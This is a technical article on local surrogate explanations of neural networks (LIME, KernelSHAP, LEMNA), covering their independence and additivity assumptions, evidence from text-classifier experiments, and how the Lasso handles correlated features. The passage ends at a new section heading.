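# LIME, LEMNA and Lasso-based attribution: local explanations of neural networks and their assumptions about input independence

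## What a local surrogate explanation is, and where independence enters

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that an analyst fits to imitate the outputs of a complex model, such as a neural network, near one input. The surrogate has one weight for each feature of the input that a person can recognise, such as a word, a patch of an image or a column of a table. These weights, called attributions, serve as the explanation of the prediction, and each is a score for how much its feature contributed.

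The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). LEMNA, published two years after LIME, adapts the idea to security software, and more recent work applies it to language models, treating passages of the prompt as features. Engineers use the term "surrogate model" differently, to mean a fast emulator that replaces a slow simulation, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

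People mostly want a single prediction explained because somebody has to act on it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu to decide whether to accept the prediction. A global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, would be less useful to her, because a feature can matter a great deal on average and hardly at all for this patient. Explanations of single predictions can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In one dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues mention, the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and validation data, so a model could score well by relying on it. This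 would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but easy to notice if the ID number appeared at the top of a list of attributions.

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they require. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output changes as each input value changes by an infinitesimal amount, which requires the network's architecture and parameters. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, call these methods "whitebox" and note that the units of a network often have saturated ranges, in which a small change of input produces no change of output, so the gradient can be zero even for a feature that matters. Query-only methods, which they call "blackbox", require only that the analyst can send inputs and record outputs, so they suit pre-trained networks whose internals are unavailable and models without usable gradients, such as a random forest (a vote among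 many decision trees).

Local surrogate methods need only query access to the model, but a single explanation commonly takes thousands of queries. They are among the many methods that remove part of the input and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods, including LIME. These methods differ in how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they turn the results into scores. Local surrogates use regression to produce the scores.

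### The recipe

The procedure has five steps, and most variants change only one or two of them.

The analyst first chooses features that a person can read. For text, these are the words themselves, though the network may represent each word as a long vector of numbers. For images, they are usually superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For tables, they are columns or ranges within columns, such as "age between 30 and 40". This choice limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A list of present and absent patches can't explain that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

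The analyst next creates masks. For an input with *d* features, a mask is a vector of *d* ones and zeros, where one means keeping the feature and zero means removing it. To remove a feature, the analyst deletes a word from a text or replaces it with a placeholder, fills an image patch with grey or an average colour, or replaces a value in a table with another, typically one drawn from the training data. The altered copy is a perturbation of the input. For example, *LIME-LLM* (2026) applies the mask (0, 1, 0, 1) to "The movie was bad" to get "movie bad". There are 2^*d* possible masks, more than a million for a text of twenty words, so the analyst draws a random sample of them.

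The analyst then runs the model on each perturbed input and records the output, usually the probability of one class. If the model has several classes, each needs a separate explanation.

Because the explanation is supposed to be local, perturbations close to the original input should count for more. LIME gives each perturbation the sample weight

π = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the perturbation and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance between masks, D² is simply the number of features removed. With σ² = 10, a perturbation that lacks five features has weight 0.61 and one that lacks twenty has weight 0.14. Nothing in the data dictates σ. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, count its tuning among LIME's difficulties, especially when there are many features.

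The last step is the regression. Weighted least squares finds the numbers w₀, w₁, …, w_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ ( yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ )²

Here *i* indexes the perturbations and *j* the features. The model's output on perturbation *i* is yᵢ, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if that perturbation keeps feature *j* and 0 otherwise. The surrogate's output with every feature removed is w₀, and wⱼ is the amount that keeping feature *j* adds to that output. The bracket is the surrogate's error on one perturbation, and πᵢ is the sample weight from the previous step. In some versions for tabular data, zᵢⱼ is the column's altered value instead of 0 or 1.

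With hundreds of features, hundreds of non-zero weights would explain little. The Lasso therefore adds a penalty on the size of the weights and minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ ( yᵢ − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ )² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The analyst sets λ. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to weighted least squares. As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero, until only a short list of features is left. Other penalties can replace the Lasso penalty. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes the objective with a general penalty, λR, where R may be any measure of the weights' complexity. LIME itself uses the Lasso only to choose the features, then refits their weights by least squares.

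The analyst reads the explanation from the surrogate's weights. A weight of 0.3 on "bad" means that, near this sentence, keeping the word raises the surrogate's output by 0.3. Whether it also raises the model's output by that much depends on the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the model. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating fidelity on the perturbations. This is a sensible check, but a good result shows agreement on altered copies of the sentence, which may look nothing like real inputs.

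*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes KernelSHAP, which runs the same regression without a penalty and with different sample weights. These weights are chosen so that the fitted coefficients equal Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. LIME's sample weights fall steadily as more features are removed, while KernelSHAP's are highest for masks that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine has weight 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has weight of about 0.0014.

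### Three assumptions under one name

A very small model can separate the assumptions behind this recipe. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Removing a feature sets it to zero, so the four masks (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Independent sampling means assuming that the analyst can alter each feature without regard to the values of the others. This is a problem when features depend on each other in real data. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce off-distribution inputs, which real data would not contain.

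Additivity is the assumption that the combined effect of several features is the sum of their separate effects. The product violates this assumption because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1.

The regression uses a table with a row for each perturbation and a column for each feature, and it requires the columns to be only weakly correlated. If two columns are nearly the same, the fit cannot reliably separate the effects of the two features.

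For the product model, least squares with equal sample weights on the four masks gives w₁ = w₂ = ½ and w₀ = −¼. This fit is off by ¼ on each of the four masks. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which each feature does contribute separately, has the same two attributions, so someone who reads only w₁ and w₂ cannot tell the two models apart.

Now suppose the analyst knows that x₂ always equals x₁ and draws only the masks (0, 0) and (1, 1) to keep the inputs realistic. This removes the off-distribution inputs, and an additive surrogate fits perfectly. But the two columns of the regression are now identical, so any pair of weights that sums to one fits equally well, such as ½ and ½, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. Independent coin flips for each mask entry keep the columns uncorrelated but also generate the unrealistic inputs. Because fixing one assumption can break another, it is useful to consider them separately.

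Correlated variables also cause problems in ordinary regression. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) examines a dataset on superconductors in which one variable, a weighted mean of atomic radii, has a variance inflation factor of around 10,000. That factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other variables predict this one, so the others account for about 99.99 per cent of its variance. Although the variable is almost entirely redundant, it has one of the largest weights in the fitted regression.

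How much harm off-distribution inputs do is more open to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explainable AI is causal inference under another name, holds that a model behaves arbitrarily on such inputs and that LIME's surrogate ends up describing that behaviour. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) notes that if a table has a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation and LIME alters those columns one by one, it produces people with two occupations or none. Redrawing the occupation as a whole avoids this but still ignores the person's age and education. But the output on a strange input is still a fact about the function the model computes. Patel cites work by Chen and colleagues, who framed the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data" and argued that neither is correct for every purpose. Strange inputs are of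 some use to an analyst who wants to know what the function does with its arguments, but they are mostly noise to someone who wants to know what drives predictions on actual applicants or patients.

Additivity can fail even when the features are independent in the data. Amoukou and Brunel construct a model that computes a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ if x₆ is zero or below, and a weighted sum of x₃ and x₄ otherwise. When x₆ is below zero, x₃ and x₄ do not affect the prediction. Yet they generally receive nonzero Shapley values, even with independent features and exact calculation, because the averaging includes cases where x₆ is above zero. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also struggles to find the right features for this model.

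Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reach the same separation by a different method. They rebuild a model's predictions by adding up one curve per feature, which gives the model's average prediction at each value of that feature. They prove that when the features are independent, this sum is the best possible additive summary, so any remaining error comes from interactions that no additive description could capture. The guarantee no longer holds when features are dependent. On their real datasets, other explanation methods beat this sum in 48 per cent of the combinations of dataset, model and method.

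The literature often uses the phrase "feature independence" for several different things. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that methods like LIME "assume features are independent". They objected that recurrent networks, which process a sequence element by element, model dependencies between its elements. They therefore changed the regression to a fused lasso, which penalises differences between the weights of adjacent features. They treated the linearity of the surrogate as a separate assumption and addressed it separately. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) uses "LIME's fundamental assumption of feature independence" to refer to the perturbation step, in which LIME varies each feature separately and may generate unrealistic samples. In *bLIMEy* (2019), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend a linear surrogate as long as its features are "reasonably" independent,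 which is a condition on the columns of the regression. When Amoukou and Brunel write of independent features, they mean features that are independent in the data, regardless of how the explanation method treats them.

Lundberg and Lee write that "feature independence and model linearity are two optional assumptions" that simplify the calculation. Independence lets the analyst fill in missing features without regard to the ones that remain, and linearity lets the analyst replace the possible values of a missing feature with their average. KernelSHAP is usually run with the independence assumption, so it can still evaluate the model on off-distribution inputs, even though it weights samples differently from LIME.

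A claim to have dropped the independence assumption should therefore be checked against the step of the method that changed. A new penalty on the weights does not make the perturbations realistic. If the sampler is made more realistic instead, an additive surrogate is still additive, and the columns it is fitted to may well be more strongly correlated.

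## LIME explaining a text classifier word by word

LIME's best-known text example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on part of 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to online discussion groups. The classifier is a support vector machine, which classifies a message by its similarity to selected training messages. Each message is represented as a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. The classifier's accuracy was 94 per cent on messages kept out of training.

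The LIME explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to the subject of either class. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belong to the atheism class, so the word predicts the class very well within this collection but is useless outside it. Accuracy on the held-out messages could not reveal this fault, because those messages have the same kind of headers. Removing the headers does not solve the problem, since the classifier then relies on the names of people who posted often.

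To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages for each class. Its accuracy on these was 57.3 per cent, not much better than chance. A second version, trained after many of the misleading words were removed by hand, reached 69.0 per cent on the web pages but was less accurate than the first on the newsgroup test messages, at 88.6 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two by newsgroup accuracy would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

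### How LIME gets from the message to the weights

LIME's explanation of an input x is the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, G is a family of simple models, L is the weighted squared error from the regression step, and Ω is a penalty on the surrogate's complexity. For text, G contains linear models with one weight per distinct word, and Ω is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so an explanation can contain at most K words. Finding the best K words exactly would require comparing every possible set, about 1.2 billion of them for six words out of a hundred, so LIME uses the Lasso to select the words instead.

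For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to *d* equally likely. It then draws a random set of that many words and deletes every occurrence of each. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) documents this procedure from the released code. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version, which instead flips a fair coin for each patch. With a hundred features, about 96 per cent of coin-flip masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, compared with only 21 per cent of the text sampler's masks. The rest of the text sampler's masks range from nearly complete texts to nearly empty ones.

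This makes the regression's columns correlated, because a mask that keeps one word is more likely than average to keep many. In a long text, the correlation between any two columns is about one third before the samples are weighted. The corresponding variance inflation factor is only about 1.5, so the correlation is weak enough for thousands of perturbations to separate the words' effects.

The sample weight depends on the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. For a mask that keeps a share *q* of the words, this distance is 1 − √q, and the weight in the released code is

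π = exp( −(1 − √q)² / 2ν² )

The default kernel width is ν = 0.25, which users enter as 25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100. A text missing a tenth of its words has weight 0.98, one missing half has weight 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has weight 0.02. When samples from a long text are weighted by the kernel, they lack about 30 per cent of its words on average, so the neighbourhood is not very local.

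Some words in the newsgroup example depend on each other, although LIME samples them independently. Many messages have a header line named "NNTP-Posting-Host", so "Posting" and "Host" tend to appear together, but LIME often deletes one and keeps the other. This does little harm to an explanation meant to be true to the model, because this classifier has a separate input for each word and computes a similarity for any bag of words, however unusual. An explanation meant to be true to the data would have more reason to treat the two words as a single clue.

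### What the 2016 experiments measured

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. They limited each model to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words it used. With 15,000 perturbations and ten words per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

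A simpler method that greedily removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output. Suppose a tree classifies a review as positive if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and the review contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, but LIME randomly removes many words at once. About a third of its perturbations delete both words, and those perturbations show that the words matter.

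The recall test is still easy. The logistic regressions and trees take bags of words as input, so word order cannot affect their predictions. Recall also measures only whether a word appears in the explanation, not whether its weight has the right size or sign.

Other experiments tested what people could do with the explanations. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the two newsgroup classifiers by reading explanations of up to six messages, with up to six words in each. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing messages had 100 participants. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages whichever method they saw, but better with LIME than with greedy removal. They also did better when the messages were chosen so that their explanations covered many different important words than when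 the messages were chosen at random.

In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people each produced a classifier in the first round, and by the end of the third round there were 250 classifiers descended from those ten. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had no training in machine learning and did not know about those pages. One chain of three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work.

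In the best-remembered study, which used images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The classifier had got two of the ten wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

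These are large changes, but the same students answered the same questions twice about the same pictures. There was no comparison group that looked again without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also easy for LIME to reveal, since snow fills whole patches of an image and the classifier responded to it directly. None of the 2016 experiments tested LIME on inputs with a known answer where the features were correlated or their order determined the output.

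Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged several limits. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no sparse linear surrogate that is faithful to it. They kept K constant, although different readers and inputs might call for different lengths. They left open how many perturbations an explanation needs, but judged the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the sample weights. They also proposed, but did not run, a user study comparing linear surrogates with other simple models such as decision trees.

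### What the weights converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau studied what LIME computes when the number of perturbations is very large. They analysed the default code for text but left out the step that selects K words, so every word in the text gets a weight. The code fits these weights with ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, but with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words the penalty is too small to matter.

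Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights settle around a fixed vector that depends only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The number of perturbations the proof requires grows with *d*⁹ and with exp(10/ν²). At the default kernel width, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem is no practical guide to how many perturbations to use. However, when they ran LIME a hundred times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using 5,000 perturbations each time, the weights clustered around the predicted values.

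The formula for the limit is long, but it becomes readable when the kernel is so wide that all perturbations count equally. For a long text, the weight of word *j* is then approximately

wⱼ ≈ 3 × ( average output when word *j* is kept − typical average output when some other word is kept )

LIME gives a word a large weight if the model's output tends to be higher for the perturbed texts that contain it. The weight averages the word's effect over many versions of the text with other words deleted, so the word's effect in the original text is only one part of that average.

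The limit is also linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. Many models, including random forests, are sums of simpler pieces, and an analyst can work out the weights piece by piece.

For a model that outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, the limit gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. For a model that outputs 1 only if *p* particular words are all present, the formula gives each of them about

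6 / ( (p + 1)(p + 2) )

in a long text with a wide kernel. That is one half each for two words and 0.3 each for three. Words the model ignores get weights close to zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau apply this to a small decision tree that outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing z for the presence of each word, the model is

z_food + z_about × z_everything − z_food × z_about × z_everything

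The weight of "food" is therefore roughly 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the weights of "about" and "everything" are each roughly 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In a review that contains all three, LIME identifies the right words and ranks "food", the root of the tree, first. However, the reader cannot tell from these weights that "about" has no effect without "everything", or that neither word matters when "food" is present.

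LIME also explains linear models well, although it inflates the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau consider classifiers that receive TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection. The usual procedure then scales the values so that their squares sum to one. When LIME deletes some words, this scaling raises the values of those that remain, so the effect of deleting one word depends on which others are deleted, even though the model is linear. LIME's weight for each word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. The inflation is roughly the same for every word, provided no single word dominates the text, so the words keep their ranking.

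The kernel width ν is more troublesome. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" has a negative weight when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when ν exceeds 0.2. Each weight correctly describes an average over a different neighbourhood. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose between these widths, and they find the default width unsatisfactory in many respects.

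### When one word reverses another

Models that read word order can treat "not good" as the opposite of "good". Consider a score that is −1 if "not" and "good" are both present, +1 if only "good" is present, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose the text is "not good" and all four masks are equally likely and have equal sample weights. Least squares then gives "not" a weight of −1 and "good" a weight of 0, with an intercept of ½.

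| "not" | "good" | Model's score | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | 0 | +½ |
| kept | removed | 0 | −½ |
| removed | kept | +1 | +½ |
| kept | kept | −1 | −½ |

Each word's weight is the mean score with the word kept minus the mean score with it removed. For "not", the means are −½ and +½, so the weight is −1. For "good", the scores are +1 and −1 with the word kept and both 0 with it removed, so both means are 0 and the weight is 0. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for coin-flip masks gives the same two weights. It sets each weight to twice the difference between the mean score with the feature kept and the overall mean.

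The score is always 0 without "good", and "not" has no effect by itself, yet a reader would conclude from this explanation that "good" is irrelevant and "not" is a negative word. "Good" raises the score when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present, but a single weight can give only the average of these effects. The error comes from the linear model's assumption that the effects of words are additive. The masks do not cause it, since they cover every combination of words and their columns are uncorrelated.

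The surrogate misses the model's score by ½ on each of the four masks and accounts for only half of the variance in the scores. An analyst who checks fidelity, as advised, would see that something is wrong, but not which words are responsible. Adding a column for the joint presence of "not" and "good" would make the fit exact, because the score equals z_good − 2 × z_not × z_good. However, a text of twenty words has 190 such pairs, and an explanation with 210 weights is no longer the short list that LIME is meant to produce.

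LIME's own text sampler gives much the same result. In a long text with a wide kernel, the formula for joint conditions gives −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". At the default kernel width, the weights are about −1.3 and −0.3. As the kernel becomes very narrow, they approach −2 and −1, which are the effects of restoring each word when only that word is missing. "Good" therefore appears irrelevant or negative at every kernel width, even though it raises the score when "not" is absent.

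### Planted shortcuts in trained networks

The 2016 experiments had no known answers that involved combinations or order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, supplied them by planting rules in training data. They worked with three collections of English text: short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In each they inserted special tokens, absent from the original texts, that determined the label of some examples. (A token is the unit in which a network reads text, usually a word or part of one.)

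Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. In a single-token rule, the presence of one token determines the label. In a token-in-context rule, a token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. In an ordered-pair rule, texts with either label contain the same two tokens, and their order determines the label. The researchers also inserted individual tokens from the two-token rules into ordinary examples, without changing the labels, so that the networks would not treat special tokens as a sign of an artificial example.

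They trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixed data. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates every token in a text to every other through a mechanism called attention, and an LSTM is a recurrent network. The trained networks scored at least 99.7 per cent on test examples whose labels followed the planted rule, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the networks trained on the mixed data used the planted tokens, so a faithful explanation should rank those tokens at the top.

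The measure was precision: the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the rule, taking one token for the single-token rule and two for the others. With 3,000 perturbations, and with a placeholder for unknown words in the gaps, Bastings and colleagues obtained these results for LIME on BERT:

| Texts | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
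| Long film reviews | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Toxic comments | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

A method that always found exactly one of the two tokens would score 0.5 on the two-token rules. LIME scored 0.59 on toxic comments, which is not far above that. Its near-perfect results on single tokens are weak evidence of how well it handles two.

Too few perturbations can explain only some of the lost precision. On long reviews with an ordered pair, precision rose from 0.44 with 100 perturbations to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. A more likely cause is that removing either token switches the rule off, so in most perturbations the output depends on ordinary words like "dull" or "moving". LIME then gives these words weight, although they did not decide the output for the original text. Two tokens that work only jointly also get smaller weights, so ordinary words can more easily outrank them.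 Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A gradient-based method, which scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, did recover the answer from BERT. Its precision was 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings and at least 0.87 in the other two. On the LSTM, its precision stayed around 0.5 in six of the nine settings, and LIME did better on every two-token rule, with precision between 0.66 and 0.85. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences mean little. Even with a perfect score on the ordered pair, highlighting the two tokens would not show the reader that their order mattered.

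### Broken sentences

Deleting half the words in a text leaves a bag-of-words classifier with a shorter text, but it leaves a transformer with a broken sentence, which is off-distribution because few such sentences appeared in its training data. *LIME-LLM* attributes unfaithful surrogates to these fragments and examines how to replace them with fluent text. Deletion also shifts every later word to a new position, while substituting a placeholder keeps their positions unchanged.

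In the planted-rule experiments, replacing words with placeholders gave better precision on average than deleting them. On BERT, the placeholder for unknown words also did better in almost every setting than the mask token, which appears in BERT's initial training on general text. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the network adjusted to the unknown-word placeholder during training on the task, when the mask token was not used. If they are right, an unnatural input does less harm when the network has been trained on inputs that are unnatural in the same way.

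Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show mathematically why the placeholder matters. They study a classifier with a single layer of attention that takes word positions into account. In such a network, each word contributes a vector, multiplied by the attention that the network gives to that word, and the score is a weighted sum of these contributions. For long texts of distinct words, LIME's weight for a word is approximately

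1.5 × ( contribution of the word to the score − contribution of the placeholder at the same position )

averaged over the parallel units, or heads, that make up the layer. The explanation therefore compares the word with a particular alternative. If the placeholder happens to contribute as much as the word does, the weight is close to zero however important the word is. The formula matched the output of the standard LIME code closely on a review of 99 tokens, including some repeated words.

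This result favours LIME, but the network it concerns can hardly represent "not good". Because the network has only one layer, the contribution of "good" depends on the word itself and its position. Other words can affect it only by competing for attention, and in a long text each has little influence. The model is therefore close to additive by construction. Transformers used in practice have many layers, so "not" can change how the network represents "good" before it computes a score. Lopardo and colleagues caution that their approximation errors could accumulate over several layers and that their assumptions may not hold there.

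### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

LIME is still in everyday use for text. *Interpreto* (2025) presents a software library for explaining transformers that includes LIME, and demonstrates the method on a BERT model that classifies emotions. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's popularity to the fact that it is fast and works with any model, despite documented instability when users run it repeatedly on the same input. This instability seems to conflict with the early claim that LIME is robust to sampling noise.

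The most favourable recent figures come from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested five attribution methods on 100 inputs to a text model with 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of KernelSHAP all did better than a random ranking and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. One measure was the area under the deletion curve, which tracks the model's probability for its original answer as words are removed in order of their attributions. A small area means that the probability fell early, so the ranking put influential words first. On a medical triage task, the area was 0.194 for LIME, 0.211 for KernelSHAP and 0.180 for the variant.

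LIME's advantage over leave-one-out agrees with the 2016 result for decision trees. Removing words in groups detects dependencies that removing them one at a time misses. But the deletion curve has the same weakness as a fidelity check on the perturbations. Both test the explanation on text with words removed, so LIME scores better for describing any odd behaviour the model shows on such text.

The choice of features also affects the score. *TT-XAI* (2025) applied LIME to hospital records that a classifier had correctly identified as long stays. When LIME could remove any word, the area under the deletion curve was 0.742. When it could remove only keywords and clinical terms, the area fell to 0.668. With fewer features, the same number of perturbations gives more information about each, and the ranking leaves out filler words. However, the comparison used only 20 records.

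*LIME-LLM* reports much worse results for standard LIME on a different measure, which compares attributions with the words that human annotators marked as justifying the label. The test used 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME scored 0.510 on film reviews, 0.336 on hateful and offensive posts, and 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. *LIME-LLM* attributes the failure to broken text, arguing that sentences with words deleted carry no signal when the task is to judge grammar.

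The figures don't fit that account well. A ranking with no signal would score near 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME ranked the marked words systematically low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than the 0.598 that *LIME-LLM* reports for its own method. Weights computed for the opposite class would produce this pattern, and a real regularity in how the classifier responds to shortened sentences might too. A version of SHAP that also deletes words scored 0.544 on the same sentences, so deletion alone cannot be the cause.

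The kernel width used in the experiment is also uncertain. *LIME-LLM* gives LIME's default as 0.75, whereas Mardaoui and Garreau give 25 for text, the value that Bastings and colleagues also used. If the experiment combined a width of 0.75 with the standard code's distances, a twenty-word sentence missing one word would have a sample weight of about 0.003, and sentences missing more words would have almost no weight. Whatever the settings, agreement with annotators is different from fidelity. In the newsgroup example, LIME correctly included "Posting" in the explanation, although an annotator would never have marked it as a reason to classify a message as atheist.

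## Which of two correlated inputs the Lasso keeps

LIME shows the reader at most K features, so how it selects them matters as much as how it weights them. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the Lasso selects the features. This works well when the columns of the regression are only weakly correlated, but when they are strongly correlated, the Lasso may drop a feature that the model uses or keep one that the model ignores. How often this happens depends mostly on whether the rows of the regression are random masks or real data.

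### How the Lasso selects

Suppose that the columns are uncorrelated, that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and that all *n* perturbations count equally. The Lasso then treats every feature separately. If bⱼ is the weight that ordinary least squares gives to feature *j*, its Lasso weight is

wⱼ = sign(bⱼ) × max( |bⱼ| − t, 0 ),  where t = λ / 2n

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Each weight moves towards zero by the same amount *t*, or becomes zero if its magnitude is less than *t*. With *t* = 0.2, least-squares weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 become 0.7, −0.2 and 0.

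The rule follows from a condition that every Lasso solution satisfies, which *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) uses in its proofs. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if the first small amount of weight reduces the squared error at least as fast as it increases the penalty. When features are correlated, that reduction depends on which other features already have weight.

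The regularisation path is the set of Lasso solutions across all values of λ. When λ is very high, all weights are zero. As λ falls, the feature most strongly correlated with the output enters first, and others follow. In the example above, the features enter when *t* drops below 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Computing the whole path takes about as much work as one ordinary regression.

LIME's procedure, which Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso, follows the Lasso path until K features have entered, then discards their weights and refits them by least squares. With K = 2, the refitted weights in the example are 0.9 and −0.4. Refitting removes the shrinkage but can't add a feature that the Lasso didn't select.

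The released LIME package uses the Lasso only if the user asks for it. According to its documentation, it defaults to forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, for explanations of up to six features. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. Either way, the final fit is a ridge regression. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* lists the same defaults for the R version. These alternatives to the Lasso have their own difficulties with correlated columns.

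### Two copies of one input

Suppose a table gives temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. After standardisation the two columns are identical, so only the sum of their weights affects the fit. If the best sum is 0.6, the pairs (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) fit equally well and have the same Lasso penalty, because their absolute values all add up to 0.6. The penalty rules out only pairs with opposite signs, such as (3.0, −2.4), whose absolute values add up to 5.4.

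The Lasso therefore has no unique answer here, and which one the analyst gets depends on details of the software. An algorithm that starts with all weights at zero and updates one at a time gives all the weight to the column it updates first. A reader who sees Celsius but not Fahrenheit in the explanation might conclude that the model ignores Fahrenheit. The regression provides no evidence for that, since reordering the columns could produce the opposite explanation.

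When two columns are nearly identical, the Lasso has a unique solution, but it may change with the sample. If the model uses only one of the columns, the Lasso will select that one given enough data. If the model uses both equally and the explanation can include only one, small random differences between samples determine which one appears.

The elastic net removes the tie by adding a penalty on the squares of the weights. It minimises

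squared error + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

For the two temperature columns, the weights (0.6, 0) have a sum of squares of 0.36, and (0.3, 0.3) have 0.18. The even split has the smallest squared penalty, so the elastic net gives both columns the same weight whatever their order. The fused lasso in LEMNA also evens out weights, but between features adjacent in a sequence, whether or not they are correlated.

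Splitting the weight between the two columns makes the explanation more stable, but it isn't evidence that the model uses both. The elastic net would split the weight the same way if the model read only Celsius. Splitting can also push an important input down the ranking. Temperature has a total weight of 0.6, but each column gets only 0.3, so a feature with weight 0.4 ranks above both. Ridge regression, LIME's default for longer explanations, also splits weights this way, so it can have the same problem whenever columns are nearly identical.

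More data of the same kind can't show which temperature column the model uses. To find out, the analyst has to change one temperature and keep the other fixed, which produces an input that real data would not contain.

### When an irrelevant feature enters first

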